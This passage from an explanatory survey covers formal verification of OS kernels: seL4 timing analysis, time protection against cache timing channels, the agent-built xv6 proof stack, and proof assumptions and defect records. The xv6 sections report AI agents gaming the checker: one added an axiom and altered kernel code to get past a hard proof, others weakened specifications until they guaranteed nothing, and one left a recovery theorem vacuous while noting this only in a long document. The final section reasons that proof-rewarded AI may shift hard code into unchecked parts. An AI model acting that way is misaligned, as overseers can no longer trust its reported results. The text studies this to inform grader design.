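The longest path deletes an object that manages up to 1,024 address spaces. A designer who creates all objects at start-up and forbids deletion afterwards can use the smaller bound for messages and scheduling. Including interrupt delivery time, the guaranteed response time is 1.74 milliseconds in general and 0.49 milliseconds in the restricted system.

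If the processor model is right, the true worst case lies between the calculated and observed times. In a separate test, Blackham and colleagues made the analysis follow the path that the hardware had taken, and the calculated times were still about six times as long as the observed ones on average. Much of the gap therefore comes from cautious assumptions about the hardware and the difficulty of putting a real cache into its worst state, rather than from paths that can never run.

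The weakest part of the analysis was the information the team supplied. They entered limits for all 56 loops and excluded impossible paths by hand. For example, when a program replies to a message, the kernel deletes a one-time "reply capability". This cannot trigger the slow deletion of a larger object, but the tool assumed it could. The correctness proof contains invariants that could have ruled out this path, but the tool had no access to them.

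### Bounds from the correctness proof

Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, connected the timing tool to the correctness proof. They added 23 assertions to seL4's C code and proved them in Isabelle. The translation validation tools that compare the C code with the machine code could then carry these facts over to the machine code, where the timing analysis used them.

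One assertion concerns a function that fills memory with zeros. The function writes four bytes at a time and stops when the number of bytes remaining is exactly 0. If it started with 10, the count would go from 2 past 0 and the function would continue. The assertion that the starting number is divisible by 4 excludes this case, so the tool can calculate a limit on the number of rounds from the size of the memory area. Another assertion concerns the search for a capability. An invariant in the correctness proof already guaranteed that each round uses up at least one bit of a 32-bit address, so the search takes at most 32 rounds. Seven more assertions establish that deleting a reply capability never triggers the slow deletion of a larger object.

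With this information, the tool found limits for all 69 loops that have one, compared with 48 from the machine code alone. The loops without a limit contain interrupt checks, so they can delay an interrupt only for a limited time.

The tool also excluded impossible paths automatically. It used an SMT solver to check whether the branch conditions along parts of the linear program's slowest path could all hold at once. If they couldn't, it added a constraint and solved the linear program again. For a system that forbids most complex calls, this reduced the bound from 1,193,000 cycles to 532,000, or about 1 millisecond on the modelled 532 MHz Arm processor. With all calls allowed, the bound fell only from 6.9 to 6.3 million cycles, about 12 milliseconds, because one long loop accounts for most of that time.

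The bound for all calls assumes that no kernel object is larger than 64 KiB and that three slow operations for cancelling messages contain interrupt checks, which the verified kernel did not yet have. The proofs do not cover Chronos or its model of the processor, so the loop limits are much better established than the number of cycles.

Shortening delays can require a lot of proof work. Sewell and colleagues made the zeroing of new objects interruptible by adding 62 lines of C and removing 56. The proof needed about 20,000 lines of changes, which took an experienced engineer nine weeks. As a result, a system that forbids deletion can create objects of any size while it runs, with a bound of 525,000 cycles.

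### Processors without published latencies

These bounds no longer apply to current versions of seL4. According to *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026), Arm stopped publishing instruction latencies when it introduced out-of-order processors. It later resumed publishing them for its simpler in-order processors, but by then Chronos had no maintainer and the kernel had changed considerably.

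Sillitoe and colleagues have adapted another tool, Heptane, to the mixed-criticality version of seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V. The adapted tool analyses the whole kernel in about three hours and gives a bound of 21 million cycles. But this bound was calculated with placeholder values, such as 3 cycles for every instruction that doesn't access memory and 10 rounds for every loop. Heiser's overview *seL4*, from March 2026, describes the analysis as re-established, but in July Sillitoe and colleagues called the numerical results "currently fairly meaningless".

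To replace the placeholders, the researchers are working with CVA6, a RISC-V processor whose circuit design is public. They simulate each arithmetic or memory unit with random inputs and record the longest delay, then use a model checker to try to prove that the unit can never take longer. If the checker finds a counterexample, they raise the limit or correct their assumptions about the inputs. This method requires the circuit design, so outsiders can't use it on a processor whose design is secret. The researchers expect to finish in early 2027.

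Some loops in the new kernel also depend on how the system is configured. One searches a queue whose length depends on how many processor-time budgets the designer has created, so the bound on the kernel's execution time will have to be a formula or apply to one configuration. That bound doesn't guarantee that an application meets its deadlines. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a planned framework that would also account for interruptions by other programs.

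### How a cache reveals a secret

One program can learn about another by timing its own memory accesses. Suppose a spy program fills the cache with its own data. A second program then runs and reads one of two table entries, depending on a secret bit. The read pushes some of the spy's data out of the cache. When the spy runs again, it reads all its data and times each access, and the slow accesses show which entry the other program read. Neither program has accessed the other's memory or made a system call.

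The confidentiality theorem for seL4 covers only storage channels, which carry information in the machine's stored state. *Time Protection* (Qian Ge and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from timing channels, which require the communicating programs to share a time reference.

### Partitioning, flushing and padding

Ge and colleagues proposed time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms against timing channels, and built it into an experimental version of seL4. It deals separately with hardware that several programs use at once and hardware that they use in turn.

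A large cache shared by several cores is in use all the time, so the kernel has to divide it. It can do so by choosing which physical pages each program receives. Consider a cache with 1,024 sets, where each set holds a few 64-byte lines and the address determines the set. A page of 4,096 bytes covers 64 sets, so there are 1,024 / 64 = 16 groups of sets, called colours. Page number g has this colour:

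colour(g) = g mod 16

If one program receives only pages of colours 0 to 7 and another only colours 8 to 15, neither can push the other's data out of the cache, but each has only half the cache and half the memory. The kernel's own data needs similar treatment, because system calls leave traces in the cache too. Colouring also requires knowing how the processor assigns addresses to sets, and some processors use a more complicated rule than the one assumed here.

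Colouring doesn't work for a cache with only 64 sets, because every page covers all of them. When the kernel switches between programs that it must isolate, it must instead flush such caches, the TLB, the branch predictor and any other state inside the core that affects speed.

However, flushing creates a new leak. If the previous program changed a lot of data, the processor must write more of it back to memory, and the next program starts later. The kernel therefore pads the switch to a fixed length. If a switch can take between 10 and 30 microseconds, the next program always starts 30 microseconds after the previous one's time ran out. This works only if 30 microseconds is the maximum, including the time to finish any kernel operation already in progress. Time protection therefore also needs a sound worst-case bound, which seL4 currently lacks.

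The evidence for the prototype comes from measurements in which one program uses the cache in a pattern that depends on a random value, and another checks whether its own timings vary with that value. Ge and colleagues considered measurements essential because formal methods could not yet prove that a realistic system has no timing channels. But a measurement can only show that a channel exists. It cannot rule one out, because a test that finds none may have used the wrong access pattern.

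### A hardware fence for timing state

The kernel can reset processor state only if the processor provides a way to do it. If no instruction clears the branch predictor, for example, traces of one program remain there when the next one runs. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) proposes a new RISC-V instruction, fence.t, that clears this hidden state and makes switching between programs take the same time whatever ran before.

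The researchers built three versions of the instruction into CVA6 and tested them with an experimental version of seL4. The most effective version erased all state in the core that the instruction set doesn't define. This makes sense because a designer who clears only selected components has to know every component that can affect timing, and missing one leaves a channel open. However, CVA6 executes instructions in order, so the result is weaker evidence about more complex processors, which keep far more hidden state. Clearing a core also doesn't prevent leaks between programs running on different cores at the same time.

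### Proving that timing channels are absent

Buckley, Sison and colleagues, in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), formalised time protection and the hardware mechanisms it uses so that both can be linked to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. Such a proof doesn't need to know how many cycles an instruction takes. In simplified form, it can assume that the time of each step is an unknown function f:

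time = f(the program's own state, its part of the shared cache, the state inside the core)

If other programs can't change the first two, and every switch resets the third to the same value, the step takes the same time whatever the other programs did. The proof can then treat time as something else a program observes, as in noninterference. This requires that nothing besides these three inputs affects the time, which only the hardware can guarantee. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes the effort as relying entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

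The kernel must also access only memory that belongs to the current program's partition or that the design makes safe to share. Ordinary refinement doesn't guarantee this, because the C code might read an extra table entry and ignore the value, which doesn't affect the result but changes the cache. In *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*, Liang works on proving that the C code uses only permitted addresses, given that the Haskell-level design does so and the C code behaves in the same way.

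The proof was still unfinished in September 2026. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), the team had rethought how to verify a key part of time protection down to the C code, which removed the main reason the work had kept breaking seL4's existing proofs. The team had also implemented new ways for isolated programs to communicate on a RISC-V platform, aiming to prevent one-way channels from leaking information from receiver to sender through timing.

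A checker would need guaranteed maximum latencies for every instruction and memory access on the chip, plus the chip's cache replacement rules, to grade a kernel on worst-case delay. To grade it on timing leaks, the checker would need a complete list of the hidden state that affects speed and a guarantee that the kernel can reset or divide all of it. Manufacturers rarely supply the latencies for fast modern processors, and ordinary instruction-set specifications deliberately omit timing. A checker can still establish loop limits, impossible paths and the addresses that the kernel touches, since these don't depend on latencies. With these facts it can reject a kernel that runs an unbounded loop with interrupts disabled, but it can't certify that a kernel responds within a millisecond.

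## Systems verified from the processor to the application

A kernel proof assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes, and a proof about an application assumes that system calls do what their specification promises. If different teams describe the same interface differently, each proof can be correct while the combined system fails. A verified stack avoids this by using one shared description of each interface, so each layer's proof establishes exactly what the proof of the layer above assumes.

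### How the inner specifications cancel

Let H be a model of the processor and devices, K the specification of the system calls, and A a statement about what the application does. The stack needs two theorems:

H ⇒ K  (the kernel's code, running on H, provides K)
K ⇒ A  (the application, using K, behaves as A requires)

Together they give H ⇒ A. K no longer appears, so a reader needs to examine only H and A to know what the result means.

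A mistake in K usually breaks one of the two proofs. If K required the kernel to always be able to start a new program, the kernel's proof would fail, because memory can run out. If K didn't specify which bytes reach the console, nobody could prove what the application prints. But K can still allow strange behaviour in system calls that the application never makes, and H ⇒ A doesn't rule that out.

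Using one prover for all layers also means that users don't have to trust a new tool for each. As a blog post from the Computing Community Consortium points out, the same proof checker can handle arguments about machine code, Java programs and network protocols.

### Small stacks from 1989 to 2024

The CLI stack of 1989 began with the logic gates of a 32-bit processor, the FM8502. Above it were an assembly language called Piton and a compiler for a small high-level language. The researchers working on Piton asked for two changes to an earlier version of the processor, and its designer made them and verified the result. The German Verisoft project also started from a gate-level processor, but added a small kernel and an email client on top. Its hardware was a simplified single-processor machine.

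Later stacks mostly left out the operating system. In 2019, the CakeML developers connected their verified compiler for a functional language to Silver, a simple processor they had designed and verified for the purpose. In 2021, another group used the bedrock2 tools to verify a controller that switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network packets, along with its drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor. The system has one core and no interrupts, page tables or DMA. The same line of work led in 2024 to a server that opens a garage door when it receives an authenticated message, with a theorem that connects the machine code to the mathematics of the cryptography.

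Parfait, also from 2024, deals with hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret key and, for example, sign certificates with it. Its proofs run from a short description of the device's task down to the circuit and rule out leaks through timing. This is possible partly because each device runs only one small program.

### The theorem about the xv6 console

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's stack has a complete Unix-like kernel in the middle, with processes, pipes and a file system that survives power failures. The bottom layer is an instruction-set model, not a circuit, so the stack doesn't extend as far down as the CLI stack or the lightbulb system. The top layer is a statement about the serial console. It covers the kernel and seven user programs, including the shell, `echo` and `grep`.

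The theorem defines which traces are legal, where a trace records the bytes typed and printed and when the power goes on or off. In a typical legal trace, a program called init announces that it is starting the shell, the shell prints its prompt, the user types `echo hello world`, and the system prints `hello world`. If the user stores the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, searching that file for the letter a must print "again". The theorem also allows some failures, so the shell may report that it could not start `echo` when memory runs out, for example, but the command `echo foo` may never print `bar`.

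The user can also sabotage the system. The command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell's own program file. After that, the theorem allows any output, even after a restart, because the damage is on the disk. With h for the history of the console, the promise is therefore conditional:

disciplined(h) ⇒ legal(h)

Here disciplined(h) means that the user has typed only the kinds of command the theorem covers. The kernel's own invariants hold whether or not disciplined(h) is true.

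Unverified programs can run in a sandbox, which blocks system calls such as those for opening files and killing processes. A sandboxed program can still print a fake shell prompt, so the theorem allows any output until the next restart. After the restart, the theorem fully specifies the output again, since the program could have altered files only through those already open when it started.

The kernel's specifications don't mention these programs. To connect them with the theorem, the proof splits the record of the console's history in half. The kernel's invariants hold one half and an application invariant holds the other, and adding a byte requires both. When `echo` calls write, its proof must therefore show that the new output keeps the history legal. Another application could use its own invariant without changing the kernel's proofs.

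The first version of the paper, from September 2026, had no application theorem. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to prove one, they found that many of their system call specifications were too weak to show what `echo` prints, even though the kernel already satisfied them. They revised the specifications one problem at a time, and each attempt took about an hour. Version 3, from October, extended the theorem to files, pipes and the sandbox.

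The theorem covers neither liveness nor noninterference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite ordinary runs in an emulator as evidence that xv6 produces output. xv6 does not satisfy strict noninterference between processes because it numbers new processes from one shared counter, as the leaky spawn call does.

### Eight cores, devices and a power switch

The Sail model of RISC-V describes a single core, and the xv6 machine model runs eight such cores alongside shared memory, two serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk controller with DMA. All of these take steps independently, and the steps are smaller than instructions. For example, a single load may read several page-table entries, and another core may change the table between two of those reads.

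Memory is a log of writes, and every core has a timestamp, which is a position in the log. A read may return the location's value as of any position from the timestamp onwards, so it can return an old value. However, a core always sees its own writes, and once it has read a newer value of a location, it never goes back to an older one. In the message-passing test from the discussion of memory models, the writer adds two entries to the log:

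position 1: data = 1
position 2: flag = 1

The reader starts with timestamp 0. It can read the flag as of position 2 and get 1, then read the data as of position 0 and get 0. A fence between the two reads raises the timestamp to 2, so the second read must return 1.

Unlike RISC-V's official memory model, the proof's memory model keeps each core's writes in order, so a core doesn't need a fence between two writes. If xv6 lacked a fence whose only purpose was to order two writes, the proof would still succeed, but the kernel could fail on a chip that reorders them. For memory ordering, the theorem covers chips with RISC-V's optional TSO extension, but not every chip that the standard permits.

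The weak memory model still makes the proof harder. The proof that extended SeKVM's verification to Arm relies on the kernel synchronising its shared accesses, but xv6 deliberately uses some shared flags without locks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore prove those parts directly on the weak memory model, and report that no earlier proof of a whole kernel had done so.

Instruction fetches have their own timestamp, so a core may keep executing old code until the kernel runs the fence.i instruction. The model also includes a power switch. Each time the power comes on, memory contains the kernel's bytes, and the cores' registers contain arbitrary values except where the standard specifies them. The disk keeps its contents when the power is off. It writes each sector completely or not at all, but a power failure can interrupt a longer write between two sectors.

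### Ownership instead of interleavings

Like the CertiKOS proofs, the xv6 proof deals with one core at a time. Its framework, MachCSL, uses concurrent separation logic, whose basic statement, a ↦ v, means that location a contains v and that no other thread owns a. Suppose a lock protects a counter:

```
acquire(lock)        // the proof receives count ↦ v
count = count + 1    // now count ↦ v + 1
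release(lock)        // the proof gives count back to the lock
```

While the lock is free, the lock's invariant owns the counter. Between acquire and release, no other core can access it, so the proof can treat the increment as ordinary sequential code, even though it compiles to a separate load, addition and store. The idea resembles pull and push in CertiKOS and permissions in Verus, but MachCSL also applies it to registers, page-table memory and DMA buffers. For example, when the kernel starts a disk transfer, ownership of the buffer passes to the disk controller in the proof and returns to the kernel afterwards. Frame conditions require no extra work, because whatever a function's specification doesn't mention stays with the caller unchanged.

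Hoare triples don't fit this level. A processor has no notion of a function that finishes, and an interrupt can divert it at any instruction. MachCSL specifications therefore state that it is safe to keep running the processor forever from a given state. For acquire, with P standing for ownership of the protected data, the specification is roughly:

(safe to continue at the return address, given P)  ⇒  safe to start acquire

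The caller must prove the left side of each statement. Linking these statements function by function, back to the address where the cores start, yields a theorem that the machine is safe to switch on.

### Proofs about the compiled kernel

The theorem concerns the 8,725 instructions that the compiler produced, so it needs no formal definition of C. But any change to the source can move addresses throughout the kernel and break proofs unrelated to it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the C code changed the specification as well as the addresses. They doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair all the proofs after every recompilation, so the decision to verify the binary depended on having agents.

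Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification, and the team changed little in it apart from fixing bugs. For example, they removed a debugging command that listed processes without taking the proper locks, and made the kernel handle process numbers running out and starting again.

### Thirteen bugs

The work uncovered ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in its `grep` program and two in the Sail tools. One kernel bug involved inodes, the records on disk that describe files:

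1. Process P1 deletes a file. The kernel marks the inode as free but has not yet given up P1's reference to the copy in memory.
2. Process P2 creates a file and receives the same inode, which now has two references.
3. P2 deletes its file. One reference remains, so the kernel does not free the inode.
4. The kernel drops P1's reference, but has already passed the point where it would free an inode.

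The inode then stays allocated until the next restart, although no file name leads to it. The fix frees the inode only after dropping the reference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure about this fix because it worked differently from the rest of the file system. They added it to the main version of xv6 after the proof succeeded.

Several bugs surfaced when the proof couldn't account for ownership. Kernel messages and user program output both went to the serial port, but under different locks, so together they could overflow its queue. The proof of each path succeeded separately, but combining them failed because two locks cannot both own the port. In another case, the code that cleans up a finished process changed a field without holding the field's lock.

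Other bugs had gone unnoticed because the developers had tested xv6 only on the QEMU emulator. RISC-V processors can either record which pages a program has used or interrupt the kernel so that it can record them. The standard makes interrupting the default, but QEMU starts in the automatic mode. On hardware that follows the standard, xv6 would have received interrupts that it had no code to handle. The kernel also lacked a fence.i instruction before returning to user programs, so a new program could execute instructions left over from an old one.

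The call kill(0) marked an unused process slot as killed, so a later process died as soon as it started. This broke no invariant, but the team noticed the surprising behaviour when they wrote the specification. As with Hyperkernel's file table, a specification copied from the code would have hidden the bug.

The bug in the Sail model concerned the same record of used pages. When the modelled processor updated a page-table entry, it wrote the entry back without checking whether the entry was still valid, so one core could restore a mapping that another had just removed. The model's maintainers agreed this was an error. An agent's translation of the whole project from Rocq to Lean exposed the other Sail bug. For an expression "A and B", the Lean version of the model evaluated B, including any side effects, even when A was false.

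### Testing the model against QEMU and hardware

To test the machine model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short assembly programs and ran them on QEMU, on a StarFive VisionFive 2 board and, in simulation, on the open CVA6 processor. Not every test suited every platform. They then tried to prove in Rocq that the model can produce each result they observed. A test also passes if the model leaves the behaviour undefined, which is reasonable because the kernel theorem shows that xv6 never triggers undefined behaviour.

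The tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless differences in initial register values, but others forced changes to the proof. The original model completed disk requests in order, whereas QEMU sometimes reordered them, so the team had to change the driver's invariant. QEMU also produced results that the original, sequentially consistent memory model did not allow. Unlike QEMU, the board kept executing old instructions until it reached a fence.i.

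The Sail model and QEMU still differ in the TLB. The model's TLB has 64 entries, and the address determines which one a translation uses, so the model sometimes discards a translation that QEMU keeps. A real processor could therefore use an old translation where the model would always reread the page table.

The tests are useful evidence, but the disk tests ran only on QEMU, hosted on an x86 computer. Because x86 keeps writes in order, those runs are unlikely to have exposed the write reordering that the memory model leaves out.

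### What people had to supply

The project took 102 days. Many copies of Claude Code worked in parallel, each editing proofs in its own copy of the files and running Rocq to check them. For large changes, the most capable model planned the work and handed individual proofs to cheaper models. The surviving logs, which lack about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts typed by the two researchers. Half of these had 13 words or fewer, and in a typical one a researcher asked the agent to finish the proof of a particular function. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time.

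The longer prompts mostly dealt with design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were effective at proofs once the specification was clear, but not at all good at introducing abstractions. In the file system, the agents described every operation in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them define files, directories and the directory tree as abstract objects, and the agents could then finish the proofs. People also had to decide which lock or function owns each piece of shared state.

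When a task was poorly defined, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to the goal. One agent, asked to prove that the kernel can safely run any user program, started working through all the instructions and memory contents that such a program might have. In such cases, the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the hardest problems took three attempts each, and the researchers concluded that they had not fully understood those problems themselves.

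Agents also helped by reviewing one another's designs. One agent had spent about two days on the proof for the disk cache under the weak memory model, repeatedly revising its plan. Two other agents then criticised the plan in about ten rounds over a few hours, and the original agent finished the proof in about two more hours.

### Proofs that pass without meaning enough

Some failures matter more for grading, because the agent produced something that Rocq would accept. One agent had to verify the function that allocates inodes and didn't notice a bug that affected the function. To get past the difficulty, the agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. Rocq accepts axioms without proof, and a false one can make any statement provable. The project's build therefore prints every axiom the main theorem depends on. The final list has three axioms: a standard principle about functions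 and two that the Sail model needs. A change to the code doesn't appear on that list, so someone also has to check that the verified binary comes from the intended source.

Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier, sometimes until the specifications guaranteed nothing. A function's specification and proof were originally in the same file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved them into separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to edit. Weakening a specification inside the stack would usually cause another proof to fail, but no other proof depends on the outermost theorem, so weakening it would not be caught this way.

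The most serious case involved the theorem about surviving power failures. Near the end of the project, its statement assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so the proof was valid but showed nothing about recovery after a crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, in a long list of minor details that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the unfinished tasks had been completed.

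People therefore still have to read the final statement and everything it refers to. For the console theorem, that means 4,627 lines of definitions, of which 1,591 specify what the console may show and nearly all the rest describe the machine. The Sail model adds about 21,000 lines. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines in total, and the definitions outside the Sail model come to less than 0.4% of that amount. Anyone can recheck the rest by running the public Rocq files, which takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core virtual machine.

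## What the proofs assume and what has failed outside them

A valid kernel proof can still have a conclusion that is false for a particular computer, because the proof assumes that part of the kernel's code and all of the hardware behave correctly. The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, and its release notes record defects in the areas those assumptions cover.

### seL4's assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* first lists the assumption that the kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. These lines save and restore a program's registers around each system call and operate the hardware directly. Neither the proof about the C code nor the binary verification covers them, so the developers review them by hand. If the code that exits the kernel restored one register from the wrong place, a program could resume with another program's data, and the theorem about the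 C code would still hold. The xv6 theorem doesn't need this assumption because it covers every instruction in the kernel.

The seL4 theorem also assumes that about 1,200 lines of boot code produce an initial state in which the kernel's invariants hold. If that code handed out memory that overlapped the kernel's own data, the proofs about later steps would rest on a false premise. The seL4 team once proved the design of an earlier version of the boot code, but Heiser still listed the boot code as unverified in 2025. Hyperkernel reduces the same risk by checking its invariant before the first program starts.

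Caches and the TLB also stay outside the proof. The kernel flushes them through short machine-interface functions. The proof assumes that these functions have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. A realistic model would complicate every proof about the C code, since even reading a variable can change what the TLB contains. According to Heiser, a PhD project has finished a model of the memory management unit (MMU), the hardware that translates addresses, but nobody has integrated it into the seL4 proofs.

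A related assumption, built into the C model, is that kernel memory is flat. This holds only while the page tables keep the kernel's mappings in place. Klein and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a set of conditions meant to guarantee this, but they compiled the set by hand, and Isabelle doesn't check that it is complete. If they missed a condition, a page-table update could send the kernel's writes to the wrong physical page.

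The seL4 proof assumes that devices either don't use DMA or don't misuse it. The kernel's code never performs these memory accesses, so a proof about that code can't constrain them. If a driver gives a network card the wrong address, the card can write a packet over the kernel. seL4 therefore requires a separate proof for every driver of a device with DMA. Each of these proofs adds its own assumptions, such as the device model in the Ethernet driver proof by Zhao and colleagues. On some architectures, even a driver without DMA may halt the system by writing to a read-only device register.

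For some processors, binary verification of seL4 means that users no longer have to trust the compiler and linker, provided they build the kernel with the right settings. They do have to trust the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 project rates below Isabelle for assurance. The project considers an error in Isabelle unlikely, and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the hardware and unverified code first.

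According to an earlier version of seL4's list, the team chose these assumptions to fit the limited resources of a research project, and later work could in theory eliminate all of them. Isabelle ensures that the list omits no C function. The developers name the kernel's entry points, and the whole proof fails unless every function the kernel can reach from there has a proof or an explicit assumption, according to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum. No comparable check exists for assumptions hidden in the hardware model.

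### The trusted parts of SMT-based kernels

Kernels verified with a solver usually have more software in their trusted computing base. If Hyperkernel's verifier translates an instruction into the wrong formula, Z3 checks a different program from the one that runs. If Z3 misses a counterexample, no smaller checker verifies its result. According to Hyperkernel's README, the developers test the verifier by comparing its symbolic results with direct runs of the C code.

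Nelson and colleagues verified LLVM code, so their proof depends on the compiler's translation from LLVM to machine code but not on its earlier translation from C to LLVM. Binary verification like seL4's would cover the translation to machine code.

Kernels written with Verus also rely on trusted library functions, whose contracts the solver accepts without checking the code. Suppose such a function promises a result r for input x with these properties:

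r > x  ∧  r ≤ x

If a function's contract promises a number that meets two incompatible conditions, the solver can derive a contradiction after any call to that function, and can then prove the rest of the caller correct, whatever the code does. A contract that is consistent but wrong is harder to notice. If an allocator promises an unused page but sometimes returns one in use, every caller passes verification and two processes may share memory. Atmosphere's trusted code and unproved mathematical facts could contain such errors.

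### The defect record of seL4

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. It bases this on more than 15 years of use and on test suites that run hundreds of tests for every code change. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and further defects in unverified configurations.

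The release notes for versions 13.0.0 (seL4, 2024) and 14.0.0 (seL4, 2025) contain four security-relevant examples. A virtual processor here is the kernel object through which seL4 runs a guest operating system.

| Defect | Affected configurations | Affected versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer access when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor with no thread | Arm, multicore with hypervisor mode | 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 | kernel crash |
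| Cache operation on a page without write permission | 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | from 5.0.0 until the fix in 13.0.0 | kernel crash |
| Incorrect records of virtual processors | x86 with virtualisation (VT-x) | 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 | kernel crash |
| Cleared memory not flushed to main memory | Arm processors on which this needs a deeper cache flush | from 4.0.0 until the fix in 13.0.0 | old contents remain readable |

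All three crashes occurred in unverified configurations. A program with the right capabilities could trigger the x86 crash by creating several virtual processors from the same region of memory. Static systems rarely give ordinary components those capabilities, but dynamic systems often give them to the components that allocate objects. *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) lists only minor fixes for the following release.

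The cache defect is a harder case for the project's claim. The kernel cleared a page before reuse, but the zeros could remain in the cache while main memory still held the old data, which a program could then read by bypassing the cache. The seL4 developers considered this unlikely to be exploitable, because secure systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries, but they acknowledged in the same release notes that the defect "breaks functional correctness" for a page viewed without the cache. The defect doesn't count against the record of verified code because the proofs assume that the cache is managed correctly.

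The record is therefore evidence that Isabelle and the C model are sound, since a mismatch between verified code and its specification would point to an error in one of them. It is less useful for estimating how often a user will encounter a kernel fault. For comparison, seL4 cites a study of CompCert, the verified C compiler. The researchers ran random tests on a 2011 development version for about six processor-years and never found it generating wrong code, although every other compiler they tested did.

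The known failures of verified systems have four kinds of cause: faults in unverified code, wrong hardware models, specifications that don't match what users wanted, and unsound tools. Faults in unverified code caused the crashes in the table.

### Meltdown, Spectre and other errors in hardware models

Meltdown and Spectre are processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, illustrate Spectre with this C fragment:

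```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i];
}
```

In an ordinary model of C, a program that checks i < ARRAY_LEN before executing r = a[i] never reads beyond the end of the array. A processor may predict that the check will succeed and read a[i] before evaluating it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the value but leaves a trace in the cache. An attacker who chooses i, and can make later code access an address that depends on the value, may recover that value by timing memory accesses. A proof that only the cache entries for i, r and the array can change would be valid in the model, but its conclusion would be false for many processors.

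Meltdown lets a program use a similar effect to read kernel memory that the page table forbids it to access. The seL4 developers confirmed in *Crisis*, a Trustworthy Systems blog post from soon after the disclosure, that Meltdown affected seL4 and that a user program could use Spectre against the kernel or another program. They were preparing a Meltdown patch for 64-bit Intel processors, similar to Linux's, and expected it to slow the kernel noticeably.

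They also expected the patch to have little effect on the formal model. This makes sense because the model doesn't include speculative execution, so a kernel with the flaw and one without it can satisfy the same functional specification. The rules for verified C code forbid function pointers, and Trustworthy Systems thought this might protect the kernel from one variant of Spectre, though they called the benefit entirely coincidental.

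Meltdown and Spectre reveal data through timing channels, which seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover. Kernel models normally make the more basic, unstated assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer attacks violate this assumption by accessing certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. An attacker may therefore be able to change a page table without executing any instruction that the kernel would forbid.

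Even a carefully tested instruction-set model can contain such errors. Arm's manual marks some results as UNKNOWN and allows them to vary from one moment to the next. Murray and van Oorschot found that one Arm model represents all of them with a single constant, ARB. For two reads of an UNKNOWN value, the model therefore gives:

first = ARB  ∧  second = ARB  ⇒  first = second

They consider this harmless for the isolation properties that other researchers had proved with the model. But code that relied on the two values being equal could pass verification and fail on a real chip.

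### Specifications that miss what users wanted

Hyperkernel's file table is a documented case of a wrong specification. The code and the detailed specification contained the same error, so refinement held. seL4 may have had a similar case. The seL4 project describes a defect in which the program managing a virtual machine changed a timer register and the kernel later restored the old value. Two engineers independently found the defect while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm. The previous release had already added a build configuration for the functional correctness proof on that processor, so the functional specification may have allowed the lost write, although the release notes don't settle this.

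Developers have verified the main loop of Microkit, a small library for building systems on seL4, by assuming that each system call does what seL4's reference manual describes. Sison points out that nobody had proved that seL4's abstract specification implies those descriptions. One difficulty is the call Recv, which waits for a message or signal. If none is available, the caller sleeps until another program sends one, and any number of unrelated system calls may happen in between. The proof must show that none of them changes anything the caller expects to stay the same. In July 2026, Sison reported that the proofs connecting the specification to the manual's descriptions were almost complete for a few calls.

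### Unsound tools and a parallel from distributed systems

The clearest kernel-related case of an unsound tool is BCF's original checker for eBPF proofs, which accepted a false proof of any formula.

Outside kernels, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. For example, one server was written as if each network read would return a whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one.

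Two bugs concerned specifications or test cases, and three affected the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could make an incorrect program pass verification, in one case when the operating system sent a signal to the verification process. The sample is small and servers have different interfaces from kernels, but the pattern resembles seL4's record, with errors concentrated where verified code interacts with components outside the proof.

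### Assumptions when the author optimises for acceptance

The seL4 defects come from programmers who wanted the whole kernel to work. An author who only wants a checker to accept the code has less reason to take care with the parts it doesn't check, and some reason to move difficult code there. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to do this without any plan to deceive, because attempts that avoid a hard proof succeed more often. One agent in the xv6 project added an axiom when it got stuck. An agent could also rewrite a function in assembly, give it a trusted contract or move its work into the boot code.

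The grader should therefore decide what a submission may assume. The seL4 method of tracing every function from the entry points could enforce this, if the grader supplies the entry points and the permitted assumptions. A submission that needs another assumption would then fail automatically. The grader also has to fix the compiler settings, tool versions and hardware model, since changing any of these can change what the proof establishes.

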